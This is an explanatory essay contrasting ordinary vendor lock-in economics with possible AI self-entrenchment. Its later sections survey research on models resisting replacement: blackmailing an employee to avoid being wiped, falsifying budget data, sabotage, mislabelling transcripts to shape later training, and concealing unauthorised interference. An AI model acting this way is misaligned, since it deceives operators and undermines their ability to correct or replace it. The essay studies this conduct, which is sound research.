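# How AI self-entrenchment would differ from ordinary vendor and platform lock-in

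## How vendor and platform lock-in works

A customer is locked in when it would prefer another supplier but stays because it would lose too much by moving. Economists have studied lock-in since the 1980s, mostly in markets such as banking, telecommunications and software, where people buy from the same firm repeatedly. Switching costs are everything a customer spends or loses by moving, including money, time, data, skills, quality and working relationships. These costs create vendor lock-in. Platform lock-in also comes from the other users, apps and services attached to a product, which the customer would have to give up by leaving.

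Unlike older products such as bank accounts, an AI system that writes code, manages files and advises staff could itself act in ways that make it harder to remove. It could do so for a goal that neither the company selling it nor the company using it chose. This behavior is self-entrenchment. From the outside, it may look much like ordinary dependence on a supplier, and a customer who confuses the two may choose a remedy that doesn't address the cause.

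### The parties and four possible causes

A business that uses AI often deals with more than one company. A developer trains the model, which consists of weights, the learned numbers that a computer can copy or delete like any other file. A vendor sells access to the model. The vendor may be the developer or a reseller, such as a cloud provider or a software firm that builds another company's model into its own product. The customer is the organisation or person that uses the system and might later want to replace it.

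Ordinary software sits between the model and the customer, and *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes its main pieces. A harness is the code that wraps a model, supplies its instructions and controls which tools it can call. A gateway stands between a company's applications and the model providers, and a router sends each request to a chosen model. An agent is a model working through a harness on a task of many steps, calling tools and reacting to the results. A customer can become dependent on any of these layers. For example, a customer may find the model easy to replace but the harness hard, or may leave a reseller and keep using the same model under another brand.

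A customer's dependence on an AI system has four possible causes, and several may be at work at once. First, the vendor may have created the dependence through prices, contracts or incompatible formats, because captive customers are profitable. Second, the developer may have trained the model under an engagement incentive, a commercial reason to make people use a product more or leave it less, so that the model's behaviour helps retain users even though no manager asked for that specific behaviour. Third, the AI system may have an aim of its own, meaning an outcome it steers towards across changed circumstances although neither vendor nor customer asked for it. The term implies no consciousness, and there is much less evidence for such aims in everyday business use than for commercial motives. Fourth, the customer may have developed undirected dependence, meaning reliance that grows from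 habit, convenience and lost skills without anyone aiming at it.

Early economic work on lock-in focused on the first of these causes, but much of it applies to all four, because a switching cost affects a customer's decision in the same way whatever produced it.

### From introductory offer to lock-in

*Lock 'em Up!*, an excerpt from the economists Shapiro and Varian's 1998 book *Information Rules*, describes lock-in as a cycle. It begins when a customer chooses a brand, the first time with no ties to any. In the sampling phase, the customer tries the product, often on an introductory offer. Customers who stay enter the entrenchment phase, in which they get used to the product, come to prefer it, and invest in other things that go with it. They are locked in once leaving becomes prohibitively expensive. Eventually they consider other brands again, but with higher switching costs than the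 first time. The supplier usually tries to prolong the entrenchment phase and delay this comparison with rivals. Entrenchment here means the customer's own habits and investments, whereas self-entrenchment refers to what an AI system does.

The cycle is driven by investments that lose their value when a customer changes seller. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) says a switching cost arises whenever a customer makes an investment specific to the current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. Examples include the effort of moving to another bank and the time it takes to learn a second software package. When a company installs a new system, training staff in the supplier's commands counts as this kind of investment, but cleaning up old records doesn't, because clean records are useful with any supplier. The investments can cost far more than the product itself.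 *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* (Varian) cites a study of enterprise resource planning systems, the software that runs a firm's accounts, orders and stock. Installing one cost eleven times the price of the software because of infrastructure upgrades, consultants and retraining.

Once the customer has made the investment, the supplier can raise the price or let quality decline. Varian's example is the inkjet printer that sells for $150 and then needs $50 cartridges. In figures Varian quotes from 2001, Hewlett-Packard made roughly $500 million in operating profit on $2.4 billion of printer supplies, while the rest of the company lost $100 million on sales of $9.2 billion. Aaron Contorer, a general manager at Microsoft, described the effect on quality in a 1997 internal memo, writing that switching costs had given customers "the patience to stick with Windows through all our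 mistakes". The European Commission quoted the memo in its 2004 decision against the company.

In AI, the later stage need not bring a higher bill, since list prices have been falling. Marshall notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 at 20% below the price of the version it replaced. The price of a given level of performance falls much faster. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) cites studies by the research group Epoch AI in which that price fell by a factor of about nine to several hundred within a year, depending on the task. A customer who stays on an old system at an unchanged price may therefore pay a growing premium over the market price for the same performance.

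### How much competition gives back

Because a captive customer is valuable, vendors compete to capture one, and that competition can return part of the later profit in advance. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Switching Costs*, work this out for internet providers in a perfectly competitive market. Serving a customer costs the provider *c* a month. Changing provider costs the customer *s*, counting inconvenience as money. New customers get a discount *d* in their first month, everyone otherwise pays *p*, and the monthly interest rate is *r*. Since later months cost the same either way, a customer switches if the discounted month plus the switching cost comes to less than another month at the full price:

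(*p* − *d*) + *s* < *p*

Competition pushes the discount up until the customer is indifferent, which gives *d* = *s*. It also drives each provider's total profit from a customer, in present value, down to zero:

(*p* − *c*) − *s* + (*p* − *c*)/*r* = 0, and therefore *p* = *c* + *s* × *r*/(1 + *r*)

If *c* is $20, *s* is $100 and *r* is 1%, the monthly price is about $20.99. The provider gives up $100 at the start and earns it back at 99 cents a month for as long as the customer stays. The customer pays more than cost every month, but the initial discount offsets this over the whole relationship. If advertising also brings in *a* per customer per month, the price becomes *c* − *a* + *s* × *r*/(1 + *r*), which can be below the cost of the service.

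If sellers don't compete for buyers at the start, the seller keeps the gain from lock-in. In an example from the Tuck School of Business, a buyer would have to spend $100 to change telephone carriers. The current carrier can therefore charge more than its rivals, by a total of up to $99 in present value, without losing the buyer.

Real markets probably lie between the two cases. Klemperer gives several reasons why early bargains tend not to make up fully for later overcharging. An established firm can expect some future profit even if it wins no customers today, because it can win a rival's less attached customers later, so it doesn't need to give up all its future profit in discounts now. Customers who know they will be tied care about future prices as well as today's, so they respond less to a price cut, and firms have less reason to offer one. Firms may also spend the money on marketing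 instead of discounts, which does customers little good. Low early prices followed by high later ones also distort what people buy. When printers are cheap and ink is expensive, for example, people buy too elaborate a printer and then use it too little.

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) conclude that switching costs can raise or lower average prices, depending heavily on what customers expect, but seem more likely to raise them. Klemperer notes that there is little convincing empirical evidence on how switching costs affect profits, though the few laboratory experiments suggest that they raise them. Varian observes that some customers gain too, such as people who print much less than average, who benefit from a cheap printer even when cartridge prices are high.

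A seller can most easily offer a bargain and overcharge later when it negotiates with each customer separately. When old and new customers pay the same price, a firm with a large customer base tends to set it high, because it has more to gain from existing customers than from new ones. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, and it leaves room for a newcomer that pursues only new customers. AI vendors sell both at published prices per unit of text and under negotiated contracts with large firms, so the same vendor might keep its published prices low and recover the money when contracts are renewed.

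### Contracts, formats, bundles and networks

A complete contract, one that fixed every price and quality level for the life of the relationship, would remove most of the problem by leaving nothing to exploit later. Farrell and Klemperer point out that vendor and customer in effect trade a stream of products over years, while their contracts often cover only the present. A complete contract is especially hard to write for AI, because the product may do quite different things eighteen months after signature.

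Some contract terms add to the cost of leaving a supplier. Shapiro and Varian give the examples of discounts for buying exclusively from one supplier and for committing to a minimum order. Loyalty schemes work similarly. A traveller who has 15,000 air miles and needs 25,000 for a free ticket loses them all by changing airline before earning the other 10,000.

Formats tie customers to a vendor through the customers' own past work. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), an entrepreneur's commentary, gives the example of the database company Oracle. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, runs on any vendor's product. Oracle added an extension, PL/SQL, that let customers store business rules inside the database and run them faster, but other databases could not read it. Customers wrote such rules for decades, and any who then wanted to leave had to rewrite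 all that code. Customers adopted PL/SQL because it was useful, but in other cases incompatibility brought them little benefit. Klemperer mentions that Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors so that competitors' blades would not fit.

A supplier's knowledge of its customers can also make it harder for them to switch. Varian describes AmeriServe, which sold paper supplies to fast-food restaurants and found that it could use its order records to predict its customers' needs better than they could themselves. A new supplier would have had to start without those records. An AI vendor may gain a similar advantage once its system has accumulated a year of a firm's documents, corrections and preferences, unless the firm can move that material to another vendor.

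Bundling, the sale of several products at one price, closes off the market in a different way. Varian imagines two buyers. Mark would pay $120 for a word processor and $100 for a spreadsheet, and Noah would pay the reverse. If the vendor sells the products separately and must charge both buyers the same price, it earns the most at $100 each, for a total of $400. A bundle at $220 brings in $440. The bundle also leaves few customers for a rival that sells a good spreadsheet and nothing else, because the people who most want a spreadsheet already have one. When Sun Microsystems entered this market against Microsoft Office, it offered a whole suite, StarOffice, for free.

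Platform lock-in depends on what other people do. A network effect is direct when each new user makes a product more useful to the others, as with a telephone network. It is indirect when more users attract more suppliers of compatible goods, such as software for a popular operating system. These markets tip toward the product people expect to win, because that expectation attracts buyers. Early choices then constrain later buyers, creating what Farrell and Klemperer call "collective switching costs". A single customer who wants to switch can do little about these costs, because it cannot make its partners and suppliers move at the same time.

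Lock-in can develop without any vendor planning it. Klemperer observes that early events shape long-run outcomes "whether accidental or strategic", and discusses the QWERTY keyboard, which typists learned because other typists and typewriter makers already used it. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the standard story that QWERTY beat a better layout. But the keyboard still shows how a whole society can settle on a standard without any firm collecting a premium for it, which makes it a fair model of dependence that nobody directs.

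Low turnover also doesn't prove that customers feel trapped. Messer, who founded LinkShare to connect merchants with websites that sent them buyers, says that nobody was trapped in the network and that members stayed because it made their lives easier. A founder is not an impartial source on this, but turnover alone can't show whether members stayed because they were satisfied or because they feared the cost of leaving.

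### When switching pays

A customer should switch when the gains from doing so, discounted to today's money, exceed the switching cost. If moving brings a gain *g* at the end of each year for *T* years, and the yearly discount rate is *r*, the condition is:

*g*/(1 + *r*) + *g*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *g*/(1 + *r*)ᵀ > *S*

The gain *g* includes lower prices and the monetary value of better quality. *S* is the switching cost, and a sign-on discount from the new vendor reduces it. Money already spent on the old system does not count, because staying would not recover it.

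A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system to sort claims. A rival system would save it 120,000 a year for three years. Discounted at 10% a year from the end of each year, those savings are worth about 298,400 today. Switching would cost 250,000 for new tests, staff training, data transfer and a period of running both systems side by side. The insurer should switch, because it would come out about 48,400 ahead.

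If the insurer's estimate of the switching cost is 20% too high, at 300,000, the same calculation gives a loss of 1,600, and the insurer stays. The table shows how the result changes with the number of years the saving lasts.

| Years the saving lasts | Value today | Net gain if *S* is 250,000 | Net gain if the insurer believes *S* is 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109,100 | −140,900 | −190,900 |
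| 2 | 208,300 | −41,700 | −91,700 |
| 3 | 298,400 | +48,400 | −1,600 |
| 4 | 380,400 | +130,400 | +80,400 |

An error of 20% is modest for a software project, and it could enter the estimate in four ways. The current vendor's sales staff might exaggerate the difficulty of moving. A model whose training rewarded keeping users might emphasize the risks when a manager asks about alternatives. An AI system whose goal depended on staying in place might inflate the figure. Or the insurer's own staff might honestly overestimate because nobody remembers how the claims process worked before. The insurer would get the same number and make the same decision in each case, so nobody could identify the cause from the decision alone.

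A small discount can be enough to undo the mistake. If the rival took 2,000 off its price, the insurer would again gain by switching. The current vendor's ability to exploit the insurer is also limited. If the two systems differed only in price, the vendor could charge at most about 100,500 a year more than the rival over three years before the insurer would save money by leaving, since that premium has a present value of 250,000. A big enough gain outweighs any finite switching cost, which is one reason to read Farrell and Klemperer's remark that lock-in is "seldom absolute" quite literally.

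### What it costs to change an AI model

Replacing an AI model often takes weeks of engineering work, even though gateways and routers let an engineer switch models by editing one line of code. The best current figures come from the news site VentureBeat, which in October 2026 surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In Marshall's account of the results, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live system within the past twelve months while keeping the surrounding application. Of those, 70% reported at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond the swap itself, including 36% who reported more than a month, and 13% said the swap took almost no effort. For 55%, the new model did as well as the old one or better. For the other 45%, either performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to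 the original model.

These figures count any change of model, including a move to a newer model from the same vendor, so they are better evidence of the technical difficulty of switching than of the obstacles created by contracts or data. They may also understate the technical difficulty, because companies that expected a painful swap had reason not to attempt one. Those companies would be among the 53% that did not report a replacement, along with companies that were content with what they had.

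Marshall's interviews suggest why switching takes weeks. Engineers fit prompts, tools and tests to the model they start with, and then, in the words of Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, "a new model just maybe acts differently". Kus expects the choice of harness to affect results more than the choice among the leading models. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a company's own examples, also doesn't carry over to a new model. PayPal fine-tuned a model for its shopping agent but later decided to do less fine-tuning, partly because it would have to repeat the work for every new model. Having to repeat an investment in this way closely matches Klemperer's definition of a switching cost.

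Rapid AI development raises the yearly gain from moving to a better model, but it also shortens the time a customer has to recover the cost. A new best model arrives every few months, and a customer that expects to move again in a year can count only one year of savings against the full cost of moving. For the insurer, that is 109,100 in savings against a cost of 250,000. A customer may therefore reasonably skip several better models in a row, even though each would be worth moving to if it stayed the best for long enough.

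Managers' expectations about switching are less consistent. Zapier, which sells software for connecting AI tools, surveyed 542 executives at large US companies and published the results in April 2026. Of these, 89% believed they could switch AI vendors within a month, yet 58% of those who had tried said the attempt failed or took far more effort than expected. In the same survey, 47% said that losing their AI services would disrupt key functions, and a further 27% called themselves completely reliant. By contrast, IBM's *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (2026) reports that 71% of 1,000 senior executives said switching their primary AI vendor or model would be difficult. They came from 16 countries and answered between February and April 2026, according to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*.

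The two surveys need not contradict each other, since a difficult move can still be finished within a month. Both firms sell products that benefit from worry about lock-in, so their totals call for some caution. The gap between expectation and experience in Zapier's figures is harder to dismiss, because VentureBeat's respondents describe the same trouble. Most of the executives Zapier surveyed seem to have made the opposite mistake from the insurer and underestimated the switching cost, an error that leads customers to sign too easily and to attempt moves that aren't worth making.

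### Whether AI makes leaving easier

Many companies already avoid relying on one model. According to a chart in Messer's commentary, 81% of enterprises run three or more model families, up from 68%. VentureBeat found in early 2026 that using several models had become the consensus among the enterprises it tracks. Varian (1998) was already advising buyers, in the lecture slides *Managing Lock-In*, to keep a second source, actually switch some parts of the business, and keep control of their data.

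A second model supplier gives a company bargaining power and an alternative, but it helps less with moving any particular application. A firm may use one model family for customer service, another for coding and a third for documents, and be unable to move any of the three quickly. Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, uses small tuned models for repeated tasks and larger ones for open-ended work. Its head of platform infrastructure, Sudhanshu Bist, said at a VentureBeat event that in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model". According to VentureBeat's analysis, a model is easier to replace than the agent runtime, the software in which agents keep their instructions, tools and permissions. By that analysis, a customer who runs three models inside one vendor's runtime still depends on that vendor for the part that is harder to replace.

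*AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in* (Sobrado, 2026) makes the stronger case for optimism, arguing that AI now handles the grunt work of migrations, so customers can bargain harder. The stronger bargaining position follows from the switching rule. If coding agents cut the insurer's switching cost from 250,000 to 150,000, the most its vendor can overcharge falls from about 100,500 to about 60,300 a year. The insurer gains even if it never moves, provided the vendor believes it could.

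In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) considers companies that use coding agents to write their own applications instead of buying them. Such a company owns its code and keeps control of its data and business rules. It becomes dependent on the firms that supply the coding models, but Klotz argues that this dependence is weaker than dependence on an application vendor, because several providers offer comparable models and the code stays portable. Klotz expects companies that keep buying applications to become more locked in, because vendors are adding assistants and personalisation that customers would lose by leaving. Klotz reasons from economic theory and known capabilities, without data on actual migrations.

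Schieferdecker doubts that the new tie is so loose. Companies may fit their development processes, tests, stores of background information and staff skills to one vendor's models and agent tools. They would then depend on that vendor to produce software, no matter who owns the resulting code. Schieferdecker calls this "software production lock-in". The disagreement is over how much of what companies have fitted to one vendor would still be usable with another. VentureBeat's figures partly support both sides. Changing the model alone took most companies weeks, so the tie is real. But that is far less work than rewriting decades of code, which Messer describes at Oracle's customers, and to that extent Klotz's ranking of the two dependences looks right.

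Agents also find some migrations harder than others. In May 2026, Klotz wrote that coding agents still struggled with old systems that had undocumented connections and unwritten business rules. Better coding ability will presumably solve part of this problem, but it cannot recover a rule that only a retired claims handler remembers.

The loss of skills may be the least noticeable way AI raises switching costs. Klotz warns that companies that only ever buy their systems may come to lack the skills to evaluate them, govern them or move to something else. This can happen even if the vendor doesn't intend it, when a tool is good enough that people stop practising the work it does. The loss also makes it harder for the company to estimate what switching would cost. The insurer in that position would have to get its estimate from someone else, quite possibly its current vendor, or from the AI system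 it is thinking of replacing.

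## When staying in place is the AI system's own aim

An inflated estimate of switching costs harms the insurer equally whatever its cause, but the cause affects what the insurer should expect next. A system that exaggerates from habit will probably give a similar answer next year, while one that exaggerates in order to stay might try something else once the insurer stops asking it for estimates. Telling these cases apart requires a concept of intent that applies to both companies and machines.

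### Intent in a firm

A firm has no single mind, so courts and regulators look for its intent in the plans and messages of people with the authority to act on them. Apple's decision not to offer its messaging service, iMessage, on Android phones is a well-documented example. The company made that decision as early as 2013, according to a deposition by the Apple executive Eddy Cue (9to5Google, 2021). Craig Federighi, the head of software, objected that an Android version would "remove [an] obstacle to iPhone families giving their kids Android phones". In 2016 a former employee wrote that iMessage "amounts to serious lock-in". Phil Schiller, then head of marketing, replied that "moving iMessage to Android will hurt us more than help us", and added that the email illustrated why. The exchange drew attention when the games company Epic used it in a lawsuit over Apple's App Store rules (SiliconANGLE,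 2021).

The former employee's message alone would show only that people at Apple knew about the effect on departing customers, but Federighi and Schiller gave that effect as a reason for the decision. A firm can foresee that a choice will keep customers from leaving without making the choice for that purpose. A useful test is whether the firm would have decided the same way if the choice had kept nobody from leaving.

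The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) against Apple quotes internal messages about lock-in. In 2010 an executive complained to Steve Jobs, then chief executive, about an Amazon Kindle advertisement in which a woman switched from an iPhone to an Android phone and kept reading her book. That year Jobs discussed how to "further lock customers into our ecosystem", and three years later executives were still discussing how to "get people hooked to the ecosystem". The plaintiffs chose these quotations, and Apple defends its rules as protecting privacy and security. No court has yet settled the matter. *Apple in Early Settlement Talks With DOJ Over Antitrust Case* (Claims Journal, 2026) described early talks in July, but *Apple & DOJ antitrust suit reaches impasse over document collection* (AppleInsider, 2026) reported that by October the two sides were disputing document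 collection. Still, the messages are the kind of evidence needed to show intent in a firm, because they record people with power over a decision naming lock-in as a reason for it at the time.

### Grades of intent in an AI system

An AI system leaves no board minutes, and the nearest equivalent to an internal memo is the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the action, so Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) treat it with caution in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They also look at what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, and how its behaviour changed when they altered the situation. The benchmark *SchemeArena* (2026) covers scheming, which means covertly pursuing an aim against the wishes of the people in charge. It likewise separates the question of whether reasoning about scheming leads to action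 from the question of whether the action can occur without such reasoning.

Experiments that change one feature of a situation at a time are therefore more informative than a single alarming transcript. The table sets out four grades of intent, using the insurer's claims system as the example.

| Grade | What the insurer might see | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | Every report ends with advice to keep the system | The behaviour appears whatever is at stake, even where it cannot help the system stay |
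| Learned tendency | The system plays down rivals whenever a manager mentions leaving | The behaviour follows wording and type of situation, including new ones, more than consequences |
| Means-end planning | The system inflates the switching cost only when its figure will decide the matter | Removing or reversing a consequence changes the behaviour while everything else stays the same |
| Persistent planning | The system works towards staying in different tasks and by different means | The same outcome recurs across prompts and tools, with no one supplying the goal, and survives instructions to the contrary |

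Only persistent planning clearly meets the definition of an aim of the system's own. Means-end planning can serve a goal that the customer wrote into the instructions, and a tendency may not be directed at any outcome. The grades don't rank behaviors by harm, because a tendency that affects ten thousand customers could do more harm than an elaborate plan that affects one.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, developed a method for this kind of question. They vary twelve features of a model's environment, six strategic and six not, and estimate how much each one changes the rate of unauthorised behaviour. Planning is the more plausible explanation if the strategic features explain most of the variation, while a tendency is more plausible if the irrelevant features explain as much as the strategic ones.

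Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an operator's instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, they said that developers would use transcripts with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When they attached the same consequence to the opposite label, the error rate fell to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct label were the same in both versions, so the model was evidently choosing labels partly for their effect on later training.

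This is good evidence that the models planned how to bring about an outcome the operator hadn't requested. But that outcome concerned which behaviour survives in future models, so this is much weaker evidence that a model would try to keep its own place in a customer's business. The researchers also picked transcripts about surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, subjects on which Claude models often take a moral position, so the results can't show how often the same models would distort a report on office software.

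### Why almost any aim could favour staying

The best-known reason to expect persistent planning is an argument from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The legal scholar Peter Salib restates it in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), using Bostrom's example of a system that runs a paper-clip factory. Even if the system places no value on its own survival, it has a reason to stop its owner from unplugging it, because it would then make no more paper clips. The same reasoning applies to nearly any other goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals make some of the same intermediate goals useful, including self-preservation and acquiring resources.

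A simple inequality shows what the argument needs. Let *V*ₛ be how far the system expects its aim to advance if it stays in use, and *V*ᵣ how far if the customer replaces it. Suppose that resisting raises the chance of staying by *q* and has an expected cost *k*, such as the risk that the customer notices and removes the system sooner. The aim then favours resistance if:

*q* × (*V*ₛ − *V*ᵣ) > *k*

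The aim must reach beyond the present task, or the term in brackets is close to zero. A system that aims only to sort today's claims loses nothing if the insurer replaces it tomorrow. The system must also know that it can be removed and have some influence over whether it is, or *q* is zero. The cost *k* must be small enough, which depends on how closely the customer is watching. Finally, the system must choose its actions by weighing outcomes, not act from a fixed habit.

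The size of *V*ᵣ depends on what the system aims at. If the insurer's new system catches more fraud than the old one, an aim of catching fraud favours the replacement, and the old system should help with the move. Salib gives a reason why it may not. Training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, because rewarding it for what others achieve would teach it little. The system may therefore learn to aim at catching fraud itself, rather than at fraud being caught by anyone, and a better successor would not serve that aim.

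Another objection is that present models don't single-mindedly pursue one distant goal. They learn from large amounts of text and then from feedback on many kinds of task, and nobody deliberately gives them the aim of staying in use. The usual reply is that training can produce aims nobody intended. Salib describes a system that learned to collect keys and open chests in a simulated world. It was rewarded only for opening chests, but keys were always scarce during training. When experimenters gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A model rewarded in training for completing long projects could conceivably come to value its place on those projects in a similar way. The example shows that training can produce unintended aims, but not how often it produces one as general as staying in use.

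The argument also establishes only a reason to resist, which other considerations can outweigh. A system that strongly avoids deceiving people may accept its removal even when staying would serve its goal. In the inequality, such a commitment acts like a very large *k* on every dishonest means of staying. The strength of such commitments depends on training, so it has to be determined by experiment.

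### Where the interests of vendor and model part

A vendor and a self-entrenching AI system both aim to keep the customer, but their aims conflict over upgrades. The vendor usually gains when a customer moves from its old model to its new one, because it keeps the revenue and can stop running the old model. The same move defeats the aim of a system that is trying to keep its present model in use.

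| The customer's decision | Developer that sells directly | System that aims to keep its present model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Renews the current model | Gains | Gains |
| Moves to the same developer's next model | Usually gains | Loses |
| Buys the same model through a reseller | May lose part of the margin | Loses nothing |
| Moves to a rival's model | Loses | Loses |

An AI system that resists being replaced by a rival system could be serving its vendor's commercial strategy or its own aim of staying in place. Resistance to the developer's own upgrade is harder to explain as commercial strategy, but it doesn't prove that the system has such an aim. Changing models can cause problems, as many companies in the VentureBeat survey found, so a system that warns of them could be right.

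Salib's paper gives the most developed account of the conflict between a model and its successor, though it is mainly about systems that could improve themselves. Salib argues that such a system would often choose not to, because it could not be sure that the improved version would share its aims. People worry about machines more capable than themselves for the same reason. Most accounts of AI risk, by contrast, assume that the system would improve itself, since greater ability helps with any goal.

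In one of Salib's examples, a system has learned to value bending metal into paper clips. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting the clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor is better at making paper clips, but by the first system's values it is a failure that uses up metal. Using the same reward doesn't prevent this, because each system forms its own aims from the rewards it receives, and neither people nor machines can yet read those aims reliably from the weights.

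Whether a system would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself, and passing its aims on intact. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest. A system would then understand the danger before it could remove it, and would prefer to wait. But Salib allows that a system might gladly accept replacement by a successor that fully shared its highest priorities.

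Existing systems also have a more mundane reason to oppose successors that people build, because people are likely to stop running an old model once a better one exists. This part of the argument is closest to a customer's situation, since it requires no self-improvement, only a vendor that regularly releases new models.

From this, Salib predicted in 2024 that progress would level off for a time once systems reached roughly human ability, at least if the systems could control it. There is little sign of such a slowdown so far. Lynch and colleagues note that developers increasingly use models as coding and research agents in AI development, and a new best model still arrives every few months. The models may not be averse to having successors, or they may be averse but unable to act on it. The first explanation is simpler, and the experiments on self-preservation give it some support.

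### The blackmail experiments and what changed

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several developers faced removal in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model handling a company's email learned that an employee was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that earlier Claude models did this in up to 96% of runs, with Claude Opus 4 doing it most often.

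The models' written reasoning often followed the instrumental argument closely. One model wrote that its primary goal was to serve American interests and that decommissioning would end its ability to do so, and it concluded that it had to act. This looks like harmful means-end planning. But the scenario gave the model its goal, so the experiment couldn't show that the model would have sought to stay in place without an assigned goal.

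Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, later investigated why it happened. They now think it was largely because nearly all their safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. In their view, a model acting alone with an email account was in an unfamiliar situation, so it relied on what it had learned from its original training text. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to. They also considered two other explanations, that their safety training had accidentally rewarded such conduct or that the conduct had carried over from other parts of training.

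Two findings support this account. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though the model had moved further from its trained character. Training an experimental model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar tests.

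The researchers also compared kinds of safety training on Claude Sonnet 4 by the average rate of misconduct across three scenarios. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining a very similar temptation lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on examples in which the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice worked as well as the largest set of such examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero in this evaluation.

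A misbehavior rate of zero on a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere if the model was trained on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after such training, yet in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful conduct in situations their tests don't cover. Even so, the history counts against reading the original results as proof of a settled wish to survive. Stories about kind machines would be more likely to correct a tendency the model had picked up from other stories than to remove such a wish.

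### How often models act without a push

The 2025 scenarios put models under heavy pressure. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues tested agents under less pressure. They built four realistic settings that gave an agent the chance to preserve itself, acquire resources or protect its goals, and counted the share of runs in which it covertly did so. They ran each condition 100 times in three settings and 50 times in the fourth. Even with the strongest incentives, the rates were close to zero for every model except Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which falsified data in three of 100 runs (3%) in a setting where the agent summarised a budget and its own deletion was the cheapest option.

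The researchers then added text from earlier tests that encouraged the agent to act independently and pursue goals. In the budget setting, Gemini's scheming rate rose from 3% to 91%. With such text, xAI's Grok 4 schemed in all four settings, at rates of 3% to 20%. Text from real commercial products mostly left behaviour near the baseline, but a passage from the Comet web browser raised Gemini's rate to 59%. The Comet result matters more to a customer than the 91%, because nobody had written that passage to provoke misconduct.

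With the Comet text in place, the experimenters varied the incentives in ways that correspond closely to the terms of the inequality. Removing the threat of deletion, which reduces what the system stands to lose, lowered the rate from 59% to 3%. Making the agent's analysis one input among many, which reduces *q*, lowered it to 7%. A planner would respond in both these ways. But greater oversight sometimes increased scheming, by up to 25%, whereas a planner should become more careful when the user promises to review the spreadsheet later, since that raises *k*. The written reasoning suggested that mentioning the review had drawn the model's attention to the opportunity. Removing tools also had erratic effects. Removing one cut the rate to 7%, while removing all of them brought it to 63%.

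The results are therefore mixed. Stakes and influence affected Gemini's behavior in the way planning predicts, but details that should have been irrelevant also affected it, and one important downside had the opposite of the predicted effect. Gemini seems to have done some means-end reasoning once the text had put it in a particular state, but without an aim stable enough to persist through small changes to its setup.

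Google DeepMind found something similar in audits of its Gemini models. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) placed the models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the team's account of the work, reports that the rate rose to as much as 8% when the AI system running the simulation actively tried to provoke misconduct. Making the scenarios more realistic and removing the nudges tended to bring the rate close to zero.

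The team also built an investigating agent that recreates a failure and changes the prompt piece by piece. The agent examined a scenario in which Gemini summarised a budget that recommended replacing Gemini. Deleting the sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. Removing descriptions of Gemini as a powerful agent and of its surroundings as a "sandboxed environment" reduced sabotage further.

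The deletion shows that the sentence mattered, but not why. The model may have been planning around the threat the sentence described, or it may have been reacting to the dramatic wording. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the sentence but making the threat impossible for the model to affect. Hopman and colleagues did something similar when they kept the threat and reduced the agent's influence. The rate fell sharply, so consequences probably played some part there as well as wording.

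A second DeepMind study gave Gemini models coding work on the company's real internal safety software. The work was a honeypot, a test that gives a misaligned model a natural opportunity for sabotage. No Gemini model schemed without special prompting. When researchers encouraged independence but supplied no hidden goal, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, under two of ten versions of the prompt. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models.

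Researchers still find high rates when they search for them. In a fictional project that Lynch and colleagues built, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coworkers had overruled its objection to an experiment. Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. Ten other models concealed nothing in 200 runs, and an eleventh concealed its actions in one run of 20. The researchers had adjusted the scenario until it produced striking failures, partly by testing it on Gemini itself, so the result is little evidence of how common such conduct is. It does show that average rates can be low even if one model misbehaves almost every time in particular situations.

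### Role-play, unclear instructions and hair triggers

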